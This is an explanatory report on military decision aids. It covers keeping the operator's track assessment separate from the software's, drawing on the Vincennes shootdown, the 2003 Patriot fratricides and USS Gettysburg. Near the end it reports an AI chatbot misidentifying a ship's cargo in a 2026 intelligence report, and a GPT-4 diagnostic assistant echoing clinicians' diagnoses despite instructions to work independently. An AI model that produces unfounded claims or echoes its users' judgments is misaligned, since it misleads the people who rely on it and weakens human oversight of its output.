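# Keeping the operator's situation assessment separate from the machine's in military decision aids

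## What tactical decision aids do and what a situation assessment contains

A tactical decision aid is software that helps an operator interpret a military situation or choose a response, while the operator still makes the decision. Warships and ground-based air defence units use such aids, usually as part of a combat management system, which combines sensor data, displays contacts and supports the use of weapons. The operators are the watch team in the command centre and the officers they report to. On an American warship, those officers are chiefly the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the commanding officer's behalf.

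Two failures in the Persian Gulf made decision support a priority for the US Navy. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to recognise an Iraqi aircraft as a threat, and it attacked the ship. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with some 290 people on board, for a fighter and shot it down. According to Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment*, the Navy then began a research programme called TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress), which built and tested a prototype aid. An aid that simply made crews quicker to suspect a contact would have made errors like the Stark's less likely but errors like the Vincennes's more likely.

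An operator watching a contact assesses what it is and what it will do, and the software computes its own assessment from sensor data and stored rules. The operator's picture is the part of the operator's assessment that the system has recorded, and the machine's picture is the assessment the software computes. A discrepancy is a difference between the two pictures about the same object. Many systems keep only one record per contact, and a reader cannot tell whether it contains the operator's assessment or the software's.

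### One aircraft, five tasks

De Greef and Arciszewski's *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* divides the work of a ship's command team into correlation, classification, identification, threat assessment and engagement. All five concern a track, which is the system's record of one outside object, including its position, type and identity. Iran Air Flight 655 is a good example because the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed its seven minutes in the air from the data tapes of the ship that shot it down.

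Correlation combines readings from different sensors, over time, into one track, and software does nearly all of it. The Vincennes's radar picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, and seconds later the system gave it the number 4131. The operator still has to judge whether a particular signal belongs to the tracked object. One console on the Vincennes read replies from aircraft transponders (the "identification friend or foe" equipment, or IFF). Its range gate, which set the distance from which it accepted replies, did not follow a selected track, so the operator had to move it by hand.

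Classification determines what type of craft the track is, and the software of 1988 helped least with this task. In his endorsement of the investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system, as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis supplied speed, course, altitude and transponder code as evidence for that judgment.

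Identification means deciding whether the track is friendly, neutral or hostile. Aegis interrogated the transponders of tracks from five miles outward once a minute, and a stored rule could automatically relabel unknown aircraft as "assumed enemy" if they were flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The airliner was far too low and slow for that rule, but crews had a standing order from the task force to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". After identifying a track, the operator weighs its height, speed, manoeuvres and whether it keeps to an air lane. Because all of these change, the crew has to keep monitoring tracks it has already identified.

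Threat assessment estimates the danger a track poses to the ship or to whatever the ship protects. A hostile aircraft flying away may pose none. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, divide threat into capability and intent. Software can calculate capability from weapon ranges, distances and formation size. Roux and van Vuuren consider intent hard to compute because the relevant evidence may be spread across space and time, may be of almost any kind, and has to support an inference about a human mind that nobody can model well.

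Liebhaber and Feher report that experienced US Navy air defence personnel used 18 cues at this step, though a typical participant consulted only 6 to 13 of them for a given aircraft. The six most important were the aircraft's origin, its IFF mode, intelligence reports, altitude, nearness to an air lane, and radar emissions. The researchers then wrote an algorithm that imitates the process. It starts from a template for a type of aircraft, with expected values for each cue and a baseline threat rating, and raises or lowers the rating as data come in. On a scale from 1 to 7, a speed of 250 knots in coastal waters adds 0.2 to the rating, and 500 knots adds 1.8. If the six main cues all match expectations, the algorithm stops; otherwise it works through the rest of the template.

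The algorithm's ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced officers at r = 0.71. This measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right about the aircraft. An algorithm built from their cues and weights will probably share some of their mistakes.

Engagement is deciding to use force and carrying out that decision. Assigning weapons to threats is a well-studied optimisation problem. Software can handle the threats one at a time, starting with the most dangerous, or solve for all of them together. The operator decides whether to fire at all, under the rules of engagement. On the Vincennes, standing orders gave only the captain and the tactical action officer authority to release weapons.

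Computation is therefore strongest at the start of the sequence, where it forms the track, and at the end, where it matches weapons to targets. Most of the discrepancies that matter will arise in between, over type, identity and intent, where computation is weakest.

### How much time there is

For an aircraft flying straight at the ship, the time available is the distance it still has to cover divided by its speed:

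t = (R₀ − R₁) / v

R₀ is the range at detection, R₁ is the range by which the defence must have taken effect, and v is the closing speed. De Greef and Arciszewski likewise convert range to time when they set critical ranges as time limits, such as an "identification safety range" by which the crew should have identified every track.

On the Vincennes, R₀ was 47 miles. A v of 6 miles a minute (360 knots) is close to the airliner's final speed. R₁ can be set at 10 miles because, according to the chairman's endorsement, the captain had to act before the contact came much closer than that, partly to stay out of reach of Iran's Maverick missiles. At these values, the aircraft covers the 37 miles from R₀ to R₁ in 6 minutes 10 seconds. On the Vincennes, 17 seconds passed between the captain turning the firing key and the missiles leaving the rails, and the missiles flew for another 21 seconds. Subtracting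 those 38 seconds leaves 5 minutes 32 seconds. Three radio warnings, at an assumed 30 seconds each including the wait for an answer, reduce that to about 4 minutes.

The captain has only part of that time, because he hears of a track after the radar detects it. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes learned of a possible threat roughly three minutes after the radar first detected the aircraft. With the same delay in this example, a captain would have two and a half minutes if the warnings go out while the team is still assessing, and one minute if he hears of the track first and then waits for three warnings to go unanswered. The Vincennes episode lasted slightly over seven minutes because the airliner had just taken off and was still gathering speed, but the general commanding US forces in the region put Rogers's actual decision window at less than one minute.

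A faster aircraft shortens the time available but not the fixed delays. At 12 miles a minute, the first figure falls to 3 minutes 5 seconds. The missile still needs 38 seconds, and a three-minute reporting delay is longer than the time left. Time used for warnings can also be wasted. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that only one of the transmissions to Flight 655 had been clear enough, and it was sent by the frigate USS Sides 40 seconds before the launch. Crews still work with similarly little time. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024.

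An aid that asks the operator to record a judgment draws on this same budget. Ten seconds of typing costs a mile.

### What a situation assessment contains

The usual starting point is a definition by Mica Endsley, an American human-factors researcher, which the National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998) sets out in three levels. Perception is picking out the elements of the situation, comprehension is combining them into a meaning, and projection is extending that meaning into the near future. For the aircraft out of Bandar Abbas, the operator perceives a climbing contact at 40 miles, closing, with a transponder reply and no radar emissions. The operator might take this to be an airliner running late, or a fighter joining the gun battle below it. The operator would then expect an airliner to pass overhead, or a fighter to be in a position to attack in about five minutes.

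The National Research Council separates situation awareness, a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the process that produces it. For decision aids, the useful thing is the result of that process at a given moment, which is a judgment of what is present, what it means and what will probably happen next. The researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods regard situation awareness as a label for a variety of mental activities rather than a single thing. The military has often used the term much more narrowly, to mean only knowing where everybody is. A system built on this narrow meaning records perception but not the operator's interpretation of it.

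Software can in principle provide all three levels. The standard military model of data fusion, which Roux and van Vuuren review, has separate stages for estimating single objects, the relations among them, and likely consequences. Early attempts to compute a situation used rules of the form "if these events occur, the situation is S". The National Research Council found that these attempts did badly because they did not account for uncertainty, kept no memory, and did not work backward from a supposed situation to the events it should produce.

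Three other things in the operator's head are easily confused with the assessment. All three can be illustrated with the same aircraft:

- A plan is a set of intended steps: warn the aircraft, illuminate it with fire-control radar at 20 miles, fire if it keeps coming.
- A goal is the result the plan should achieve: protect the ship and crew without killing civilians.
- An assumption is something the operator takes as true without having established it, such as that the aircraft carries a weapon.

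The last example comes from Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. They point out that an officer who sees the assumption written down may think of sending a friendly aircraft to look. Two officers can agree that the contact is a fighter and still disagree about when to fire, perhaps because one is protecting a convoy as well as the ship, or doubts that the fighter is armed to attack ships. A system that stores only the word "hostile" cannot identify where they disagree.

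### How experts reach an assessment

Experienced commanders usually decide by recognising the situation rather than by listing and weighing options, as Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes. In the simplest case, the expert matches the situation to a familiar type, which suggests a response. If the match is unclear, the expert looks for more information until the situation becomes recognisable. If several responses are possible, the expert imagines carrying them out.

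Interviews and task analyses with Aegis command teams fit the model well. Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation. In 87% of them, officers matched observed features to past experience, and in 12% they built a new story to explain the events. The officers chose 94% of their actions by recognising a tactic that applied under the rules of engagement.

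Recognition is fast enough for the time budget above, but operators tend to stick with their first answer. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that participants switched templates when data conflicted with the one they had chosen. Participants fitted the conflicting data into it, and in about 36% of cases with unexpected data they supplied an explanation to reconcile the two. Morrison and colleagues likewise saw teams carry their first threat assessment through a whole exercise regardless of new information. Outside advice, right or wrong, can therefore have the most influence when an operator settles on a type.

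### Levels of automation

A level of automation describes how much of a task the machine does and how much authority it has to act without the operator. Researchers have proposed many scales. De Greef and Arciszewski's naval scale has four steps, from advice on request to action without the human. The TADMUS designers kept their prototype near the bottom of any such scale because they believed it should leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. Ships' defences against incoming missiles are often at the top, running fully automatically.

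The level of automation can differ between tasks within one system. A captain may have sole authority to fire even though software classified the track as an assumed enemy several steps earlier. It would be true to say that a human makes the decision on such a ship, but this would tell an outsider little about how the software contributed to it.

### Four cases and three kinds of override

For any single judgment about a track, the operator may be right or wrong and so may the machine.

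| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator right** | The aid can confirm the judgment, at some cost in time. | The operator should hold firm; following the machine here is automation bias. |
| **Operator wrong** | The aid can correct the error; rejecting the advice here is algorithm aversion. | If both make the same error, nothing flags it. If they make different errors, the discrepancy is a reason to look again. |

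Nobody in the command centre knows at the time whether the operator's picture, the machine's, both or neither is right. They can see only whether the two pictures agree, and agreement is better evidence when the pictures were formed independently. Suppose that operator and machine are each right nine times in ten on a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. They will agree 82 times in a hundred, and both will be wrong in only one of those 82. If the operator simply copies the machine, they will always agree, and both will be wrong one time in ten. Real cases fall somewhere between these two, since both pictures draw on the same radar and transponder data. The main argument for keeping the pictures separate is that a second picture adds safety only to the extent that it is independent of the first.

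An aid can override the operator's assessment without anyone deciding that it should. This happens most simply when the software overwrites the operator's recorded judgment with its own. The Aegis rule for very high and fast aircraft applied to tracks labelled "unknown evaluated" as well as to those still pending, so it could replace a label that an evaluation had produced.

A decision aid can also apply a default unless the operator vetoes it, and a busy operator will let most defaults stand. Defaults can affect decisions even when no machine sets them. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought that if nobody on the Vincennes had ever called the aircraft an F-14, it would have kept its initial "unidentified assumed hostile" label and the team would probably have acted the same way.

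In the remaining form, the operator adopts the machine's answer without checking it. Storing the two assessments separately does not prevent this, and neither does requiring the operator to confirm every label by hand. The system then holds matching entries from the operator and the machine, and the log looks the same as if the operator had examined the track and reached the same conclusion.

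## Engagements in which operator and machine disagreed or erred together

When a crew fires at the wrong target, investigators can sometimes recover the data the computers held and compare it with what the crew reported at the time. The comparison shows whether the crew misread good data or trusted bad data. The evidence for the cases below ranges from second-by-second data tapes for the Vincennes, to partly classified inquiries for the Patriot losses, to a single news organisation's unnamed sources for the Chinese ship.

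### USS Vincennes, 1988

Navy engineers used the ship's tapes to recover the position, altitude and transponder replies of every track, as well as which buttons the operators had pressed. US Department of Defense investigators then fitted the witnesses' testimony to that record. Times are in Greenwich Mean Time.

| Time | What the system held | What the crew believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
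| 06:47 | A new track, 47 miles away | An unidentified aircraft, assumed hostile | Iran Air Flight 655 had taken off for Dubai, 27 minutes late |
| 06:50 | Transponder code 6760 in Mode III and, on one console, a momentary reply in Mode II, code 1100 | An Iranian F-14 fighter | The airliner was sending only Mode III, code 6760 |
| 06:51 | The track closing, at 28 miles | An F-14, which the ship would engage at 20 miles unless it turned away | The airliner was in its assigned airway |
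| 06:52 | The track climbing through 10,000 feet, with no radar emissions | Still an F-14, though the captain held fire at 20 miles | The airliner was climbing normally towards 14,000 feet |
| 06:53:45 to 06:54:05 | The track still climbing, to more than 13,000 feet | An F-14 descending towards the ship and gaining speed | The airliner was still climbing, inside the airway |

The crew first took the airliner for an F-14 because of a real signal that probably came from another aircraft. The signal was a Mode II reply with code 1100. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using code 1100. The identification supervisor had set his console to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, the airfield the airliner had just left. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, so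 the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. It appeared once, or possibly twice, and the ship's main radar system never registered it. The supervisor announced an F-14, and the crew labeled the track as one. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the label.

The altitude error is stranger because the correct figure was available on the consoles throughout. The tactical information coordinator, who reported on air tracks over an internal voice circuit, had put the aircraft at about 11,000 feet before he said it was losing 1,000 feet with every mile. If the descent had begun at 15 miles, his account would have placed the aircraft near 5,000 feet at nine miles. It was actually above 13,000 feet at that point.

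General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading from his own display. Crist thought the most reasonable explanation was what two Navy medical specialists called "scenario fulfillment". They said that a person under stress and fatigue may reject data that do not fit how they already expect events to unfold.

Two more people then accepted the report without checking it. The captain's chief adviser on air defence could have seen the climb at a glance on the console in front of him, but he told the investigators that he had relied on people he knew to be reliable. Captain Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats and had set his large screen to follow them. The large screens could not display altitude in real time anyway, so he depended on what his adviser told him. Three other members of the watch team also supported the report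 of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently.

Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Crowe doubted that altitude would have settled the issue, because the contact was still closing, unidentified and silent, and time had almost run out. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The timeline gives Crist's view some support. Rogers declined to fire at 20 miles, despite his adviser's urging, because he had no electronic evidence of a fighter. The reports of a descent started after that, and he decided to fire within 20 to 30 seconds of the first one. But he had asked for permission to engage well before anyone mentioned a descent, so the F-14 label had already contributed much to his decision.

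#### Did Aegis identify the aircraft as civilian?

The Aegis combat system's identity label for Flight 655 was "unidentified assumed hostile" and then F-14, a label the crew supplied. Aegis left an aircraft's type to human judgment, and according to Crowe nothing from the sensors clearly ruled out an F-14. The investigation does not support some recent writers' claim that Aegis correctly identified the flight as civilian and the crew overrode it.

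The system held several facts that fitted an airliner, including a steady climb, a position inside a civil airway and a Mode III code, but none was conclusive. Crowe pointed out that an attacker might use Mode III, or fly in an airway, as camouflage. Five days earlier, the ships had received an airline timetable that listed Flight 655 as departing at 06:20 on Sundays. On Sunday 3 July, it left 27 minutes late. The only information crews had about airline transponder codes came from other American ships.

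The Vincennes's system recorded the aircraft's altitude correctly but did not identify the aircraft independently. An aid that compared the operator's identity label with the system's would have found no discrepancy, because the crew had assigned the label in the system. If the aid had instead compared the coordinator's spoken reports with the recorded altitude, it would have found a large discrepancy within seconds.

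The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles to the east, tracked the same flight path and received the same Mode III code as the Vincennes. But according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, her crew identified the aircraft as non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere only seconds before the Vincennes fired.

The crew's picture of the situation also persisted after the engagement. The situation report that the Vincennes sent to superiors contradicted the ship's own tapes. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public statements with the investigation's findings. Crowe had wrongly said that the plane was diving, that it was at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and that it was outside its usual air corridor.

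Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether a contact is ascending or descending and that designers separate crucial data from the rest. He also wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm or reject any report that changes the situation just as the captain approaches the firing point. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

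### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. It fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

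The table draws on *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) and *Patriot Wars* (2017), both by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led its study of the losses.

| Moment | What the system held | What the crew believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | An anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars | A missile was attacking the battery | The object was a British aircraft |
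| F/A-18: first alert | A ballistic missile track | A missile might be coming, so the launchers should be ready | Radar interference had produced a false track, and there was no missile |
| F/A-18: order to make launchers ready | Automatic mode, with a target waiting | The order only prepared the launchers | The order let the first available launcher fire |
| F/A-18: interceptor in flight | An engagement with a ballistic missile | The same | The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18 |

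The classification of the Tornado also determined whether the battery was allowed to fire. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in this war and had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Labelling the Tornado an anti-radiation missile therefore made the engagement permissible self-defence, whereas the battery would have had no routine reason to shoot at an aircraft.

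Hawley's two accounts of the F/A-18 differ. The 2007 report describes the aircraft as misclassified, suggesting that the software detected the jet and labeled it a missile. According to the 2017 paper, the software tracked an object that did not exist, and the interceptor then found the jet nearby, which the software had never classified. The later account is more detailed, and it implies that a better aircraft classifier would not have prevented the loss.

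The order to the launchers involved a different sort of discrepancy, in which the tactical director at battalion headquarters agreed with the machine about what was in the sky but was wrong about what it would do next. After the Tornado loss, commanders had put launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. When the false track appeared, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for an engagement. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, and he either did not know this or forgot it under pressure, so his order removed the only thing preventing them from firing. Nothing on the system's side corrected his mistake in time.

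#### Eighteen per cent of engagements

Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were fratricide, the shooting of one's own side. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successful and the ninth as probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties.

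The two results are easier to reconcile with some arithmetic. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Two fatal errors in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so by that measure the system almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a target. But only nine real missiles came within its responsibility. When real targets are that rare, even a tiny error rate among the friendly aircraft makes up a large share of the alarms:

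2 / (2 + 9) = 18%

An operator at the console needs this second figure because they have to judge whether the missile now on the screen is real. The calculation counts only errors that led to a launch, and a rate based on two events is very uncertain. But the calculation still explains how a crew could conclude that the software made no serious mistakes after years of drills and weeks of war without seeing one.

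#### How the Army trained crews to treat the system

The Defense Science Board found that the Army's Patriot operators "were trained to trust the system's software", a design meant for heavy missile attacks rather than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley describes a culture that emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Training relied on rote drills, and crews who performed them well were considered ready for combat. The Army's own board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

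Operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, so the system's developers had less excuse for surprise. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the operators' training and procedures did not reflect the test results. The Army let crews go on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, and it assigned inexperienced people to key positions. Hawley had warned against using automatic mode in 1992, in an unpublished paper, and an investigator told him after the war that he had predicted everything that happened.

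The Defense Science Board reported that Mode IV, the coded transponder signal that should mark an aircraft as friendly, also "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Links between air defence systems were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". Neither problem was the crew's fault, and both left the crew with little information besides the software's classification.

In a third incident, a Patriot battery's radar targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery. The Defense Science Board reported that the battery was believed to be an enemy missile system. Here the mistaken belief was the aircrew's, and the battery's radar helped to produce it.

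The Army's board and Hawley disagree about how much the operators could have done. The board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained it to do and probably never knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. So a rule requiring a human decision achieves little if the person has neither the knowledge nor the information to disagree.

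The Army later changed the chain of command for engagements and began teaching trainees how to query the system about a classification, though training did not become substantially longer. It also came to accept that the system is not always right, which Hawley regards as perhaps the most important change. During the war itself, the Air Force had responded more drastically to the F/A-18 loss by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to obtain permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

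### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that they had mistaken for an anti-ship missile. The jet was returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was escorting in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived.

The implications of this case for decision aids depend on what the consoles displayed when the captain gave the order. If they displayed the jet as friendly, the crew disregarded correct information, as the Vincennes crew did with altitude. If the software had labelled the jet a missile, the crew accepted a wrong label, as the Patriot crews did. If the ship was not receiving the jet's identification signals, the crew had to judge mainly from its speed and course, without an identification from the display. The loss of the aircraft is consistent with all three possibilities, so on its own it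 is weak evidence that operators trust their displays too much or too little.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, and the analyst had got it from a general AI chatbot rather than a tactical decision aid. Events also took far longer than a few minutes, but the episode is relevant because the claim's apparent author changed as it moved up the chain of command.

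Everything public about the incident comes from CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on unnamed sources. According to the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people described the plan to intercept the ship, two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were in the air. Other outlets relayed CNN's report, so their stories add no confirmation. US Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's requests for comment, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command had not immediately responded either.

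| Stage | What the system held | What the staff believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A chatbot's answer that the ship carried nuclear weapons components | The analyst took the answer as correct | The chatbot had misidentified the cargo |
| Report | The same claim in a standard intelligence report | Commanders took it for a normal, accurate report | The claim still rested on the chatbot's answer |
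| Preparation | The same report, in circulation | A boarding was justified | The ship was on a commercial voyage |
| Check | The report and the intelligence beneath it | Officials found that the claim came from a chatbot | The same |

Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst for Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and produced a conclusion about the cargo. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

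Next, the analyst had AI rewrite the findings in the usual format for intelligence reports, which probably did the most to disguise where the claim came from. Someone reading a chatbot's answer knows that software wrote it, but a report in the usual format implies that a trained person has weighed the sources and stands behind the conclusion. An analyst did issue this report, but its central judgment came from the machine. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and started preparing to board.

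Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot to produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding. They were able to catch the error because the underlying material still existed. Even a careful rereading of the report would not have been enough, since its format and wording were normal.

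CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before. The Pentagon already had principles that required AI systems to be traceable and staff to exercise appropriate judgment. But Schuler notes that different organisations used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

### Why no single remedy fits

The Vincennes crew ignored a correct altitude record, the Patriot crews accepted a record that wrongly indicated a missile, and an analyst in the Chinese ship episode passed on a machine-generated claim as a human assessment. A measure that would have prevented one of these errors can have no effect on another or make it more likely.

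Giving the machine's data more weight would have helped on the Vincennes. If an alert had shown that the track was climbing when someone reported a descent, the captain might have hesitated. The Patriot crews, however, were already giving the machine's output as much weight as they could, and two aircraft were lost.

A more refined rule, that crews should trust what the sensors measure and question what the software infers, would fit only some of these cases. It fits the altitude on the Vincennes, which was a measurement, and the classification of the Tornado, which was an inference. It works badly for the false missile track over Iraq, which came from interference in the radar itself, before any inference about type. It also works badly for the Mode II reply on the Vincennes, which was real but was attributed to the wrong aircraft.

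The Defense Science Board's main solution for Patriot was to give operators more control, which makes sense where a crew has been approving whatever the software proposes. It would not have helped on the Vincennes, where people made every important judgment about the aircraft and had sole authority to fire. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship also had full control, and much more time. Adding a human step can make things worse when the person does not know what the step does, as happened with the order to ready the Patriot launchers.

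Recording the source of every claim is the obvious remedy in the case of the Chinese ship. Commanders would have read in the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had checked the identification, which officials discovered only at the last moment. It might also have helped on the Vincennes, if the label had been "F-14, from one Mode II reply" instead of "F-14". It would have made little difference to the Patriot crews, who knew that the software had classified the target and trusted the classification for that reason.

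The time available also limits the choice. Officials could recheck the intelligence on the Chinese ship because a boarding takes time to prepare. A Patriot crew with a missile on its screen doesn't have that time, so most safeguards against error have to be in place before the track appears. These are training on the software's known mistakes, working transponders, and the safe return corridors for friendly aircraft that the Defense Science Board proposed.

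## Taking the operator's judgment before showing the machine's

Designers can set up the console to withhold its assessment of a track until the operator has entered one, so that the ship has two separate opinions. If the console displays "probably hostile" as soon as it displays the track, the operator has no chance to form an opinion without seeing the software's. Waiting for the operator's answer adds time, and experiments since the early 1990s have found other drawbacks.

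### What independence is worth

Suppose every track is either hostile or harmless, and the operator identifies 85% of tracks correctly and the machine 90%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of tracks, and both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%. With only two possible identities, two wrong answers always match, so operator and machine agree on 78% of tracks and disagree on 22%. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time (76.5 out of 78).

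An operator who copies the machine leaves errors on 10% of tracks, with no discrepancy to flag any of them.

Suppose the accuracies stay the same, but the operator and the machine are both wrong on the same 8% of tracks because the same things mislead them. They then disagree on only 9% of tracks, and when they agree they are right 91% of the time, hardly better than the machine alone.

| Share of tracks | Independent errors | Both wrong on 8% | Operator copies machine |
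|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76.5% | 83% | 90% |
| Only the operator right | 8.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Only the machine right | 13.5% | 7% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 1.5% | 8% | 10% |
| Disagreements | 22% | 9% | 0% |
| Agreements that are right | 98% | 91% | 90% |

When the operator and the machine disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If their errors are independent, an operator who always defers to the machine is wrong on 10% of tracks, one who never defers is wrong on 15%, and one who settles disagreements by tossing a coin is wrong on 12.5%. To do better than the machine alone, the crew's second look has to find the right answer in more than 61% of disagreements. If it always does, the only errors left are the 1.5% of tracks that both got wrong. If both are wrong on 8% of tracks, the second look has to be right in more than 78% of disagreements to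 improve on the machine, and even a perfect one leaves that 8% uncorrected.

Holding back the machine's answer prevents the operator from copying it, but the same evidence can still mislead both. The stray Mode II reply that misled the identification supervisor on the Vincennes could have misled any software that used it. If the ship had taken the supervisor's judgment before displaying a computed one, both might well have been "F-14". To reduce the 8%, the software would have to give weight to different evidence, such as the flight path and the airline timetable, while the operator reads the transponder.

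### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule gives the weight that two judgments deserve together. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds before any evidence by a factor for each piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × factor₁ × factor₂

A factor of 4 means that this evidence turns up four times as often with hostile contacts as with harmless ones. The factors can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent, given what the contact really is.

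Suppose one in ten contacts of a certain kind is hostile, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The operator and the machine both judge a contact hostile. The machine's judgment multiplies the odds by 6, and the operator's, if made independently, multiplies them by 4. With both factors, the odds become (1 × 4 × 6) to 9, or 24 to 9, and the probability that the contact is hostile is 73%. If the operator only repeated what was on the screen, only the machine's factor applies, so the odds are 6 to 9 and the probability is 40%.

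A captain who hears "the operator and the system both have it as hostile" may therefore think the contact is probably hostile when it is probably harmless. In an intermediate case, where the operator saw the machine's answer but also looked at the track, the operator's judgment might double the odds that the contact is hostile, which would make the probability 57%.

The two entries look the same in all these cases. To choose between 73% and 40%, the captain needs to know whether the machine's assessment was on the screen when the operator made the entry. Software can record that with two time stamps, but it cannot record what the operator heard over the headset. If the three members of the Vincennes's watch team who supported the report of a descent were all relying on the tactical information coordinator, their support added no evidence for it.

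Software can also repeat the operator's judgment. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4. Some clinicians saw its analysis before giving their own, while others wrote their diagnoses first and pasted them into the system with the case. The designers had instructed the system to analyse each case independently. But in a sample of 58 cases, the system's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the system had. The two halves of the sample used matching cases, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the gap.

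The operator's first answer is therefore useful as a check only if the software computes its answer without using the operator's. This is easy to get wrong in a combat management system, where the identity label is a natural input to the threat calculation. An operator who labels a track "assumed hostile" and then sees its threat rating rise may take the rise as confirmation, even though the software has only processed the operator's own label.

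### Four ways to order judgment and advice

Laboratories usually study advice with a procedure in which people answer, see advice and answer again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which examines advice from several AI systems at once, is a typical example. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and gave a final prediction and a new confidence rating. An experiment at West Point, the US Military Academy, also took a first answer before showing advice. On a ship's console, this commit-first procedure could run as follows:

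1. The console displays what the sensors measured about the track, without any computed identity.
2. The operator enters an identity and a level of confidence, and the software stores both with the time.
3. The console displays the machine's identity and the evidence for it.
4. The operator keeps or changes the identity, and the software stores this final answer beside the first one.

Only the answer from step 2 can count as a separate piece of evidence in Bayes' rule, because the final answer already partly reflects the machine's answer.

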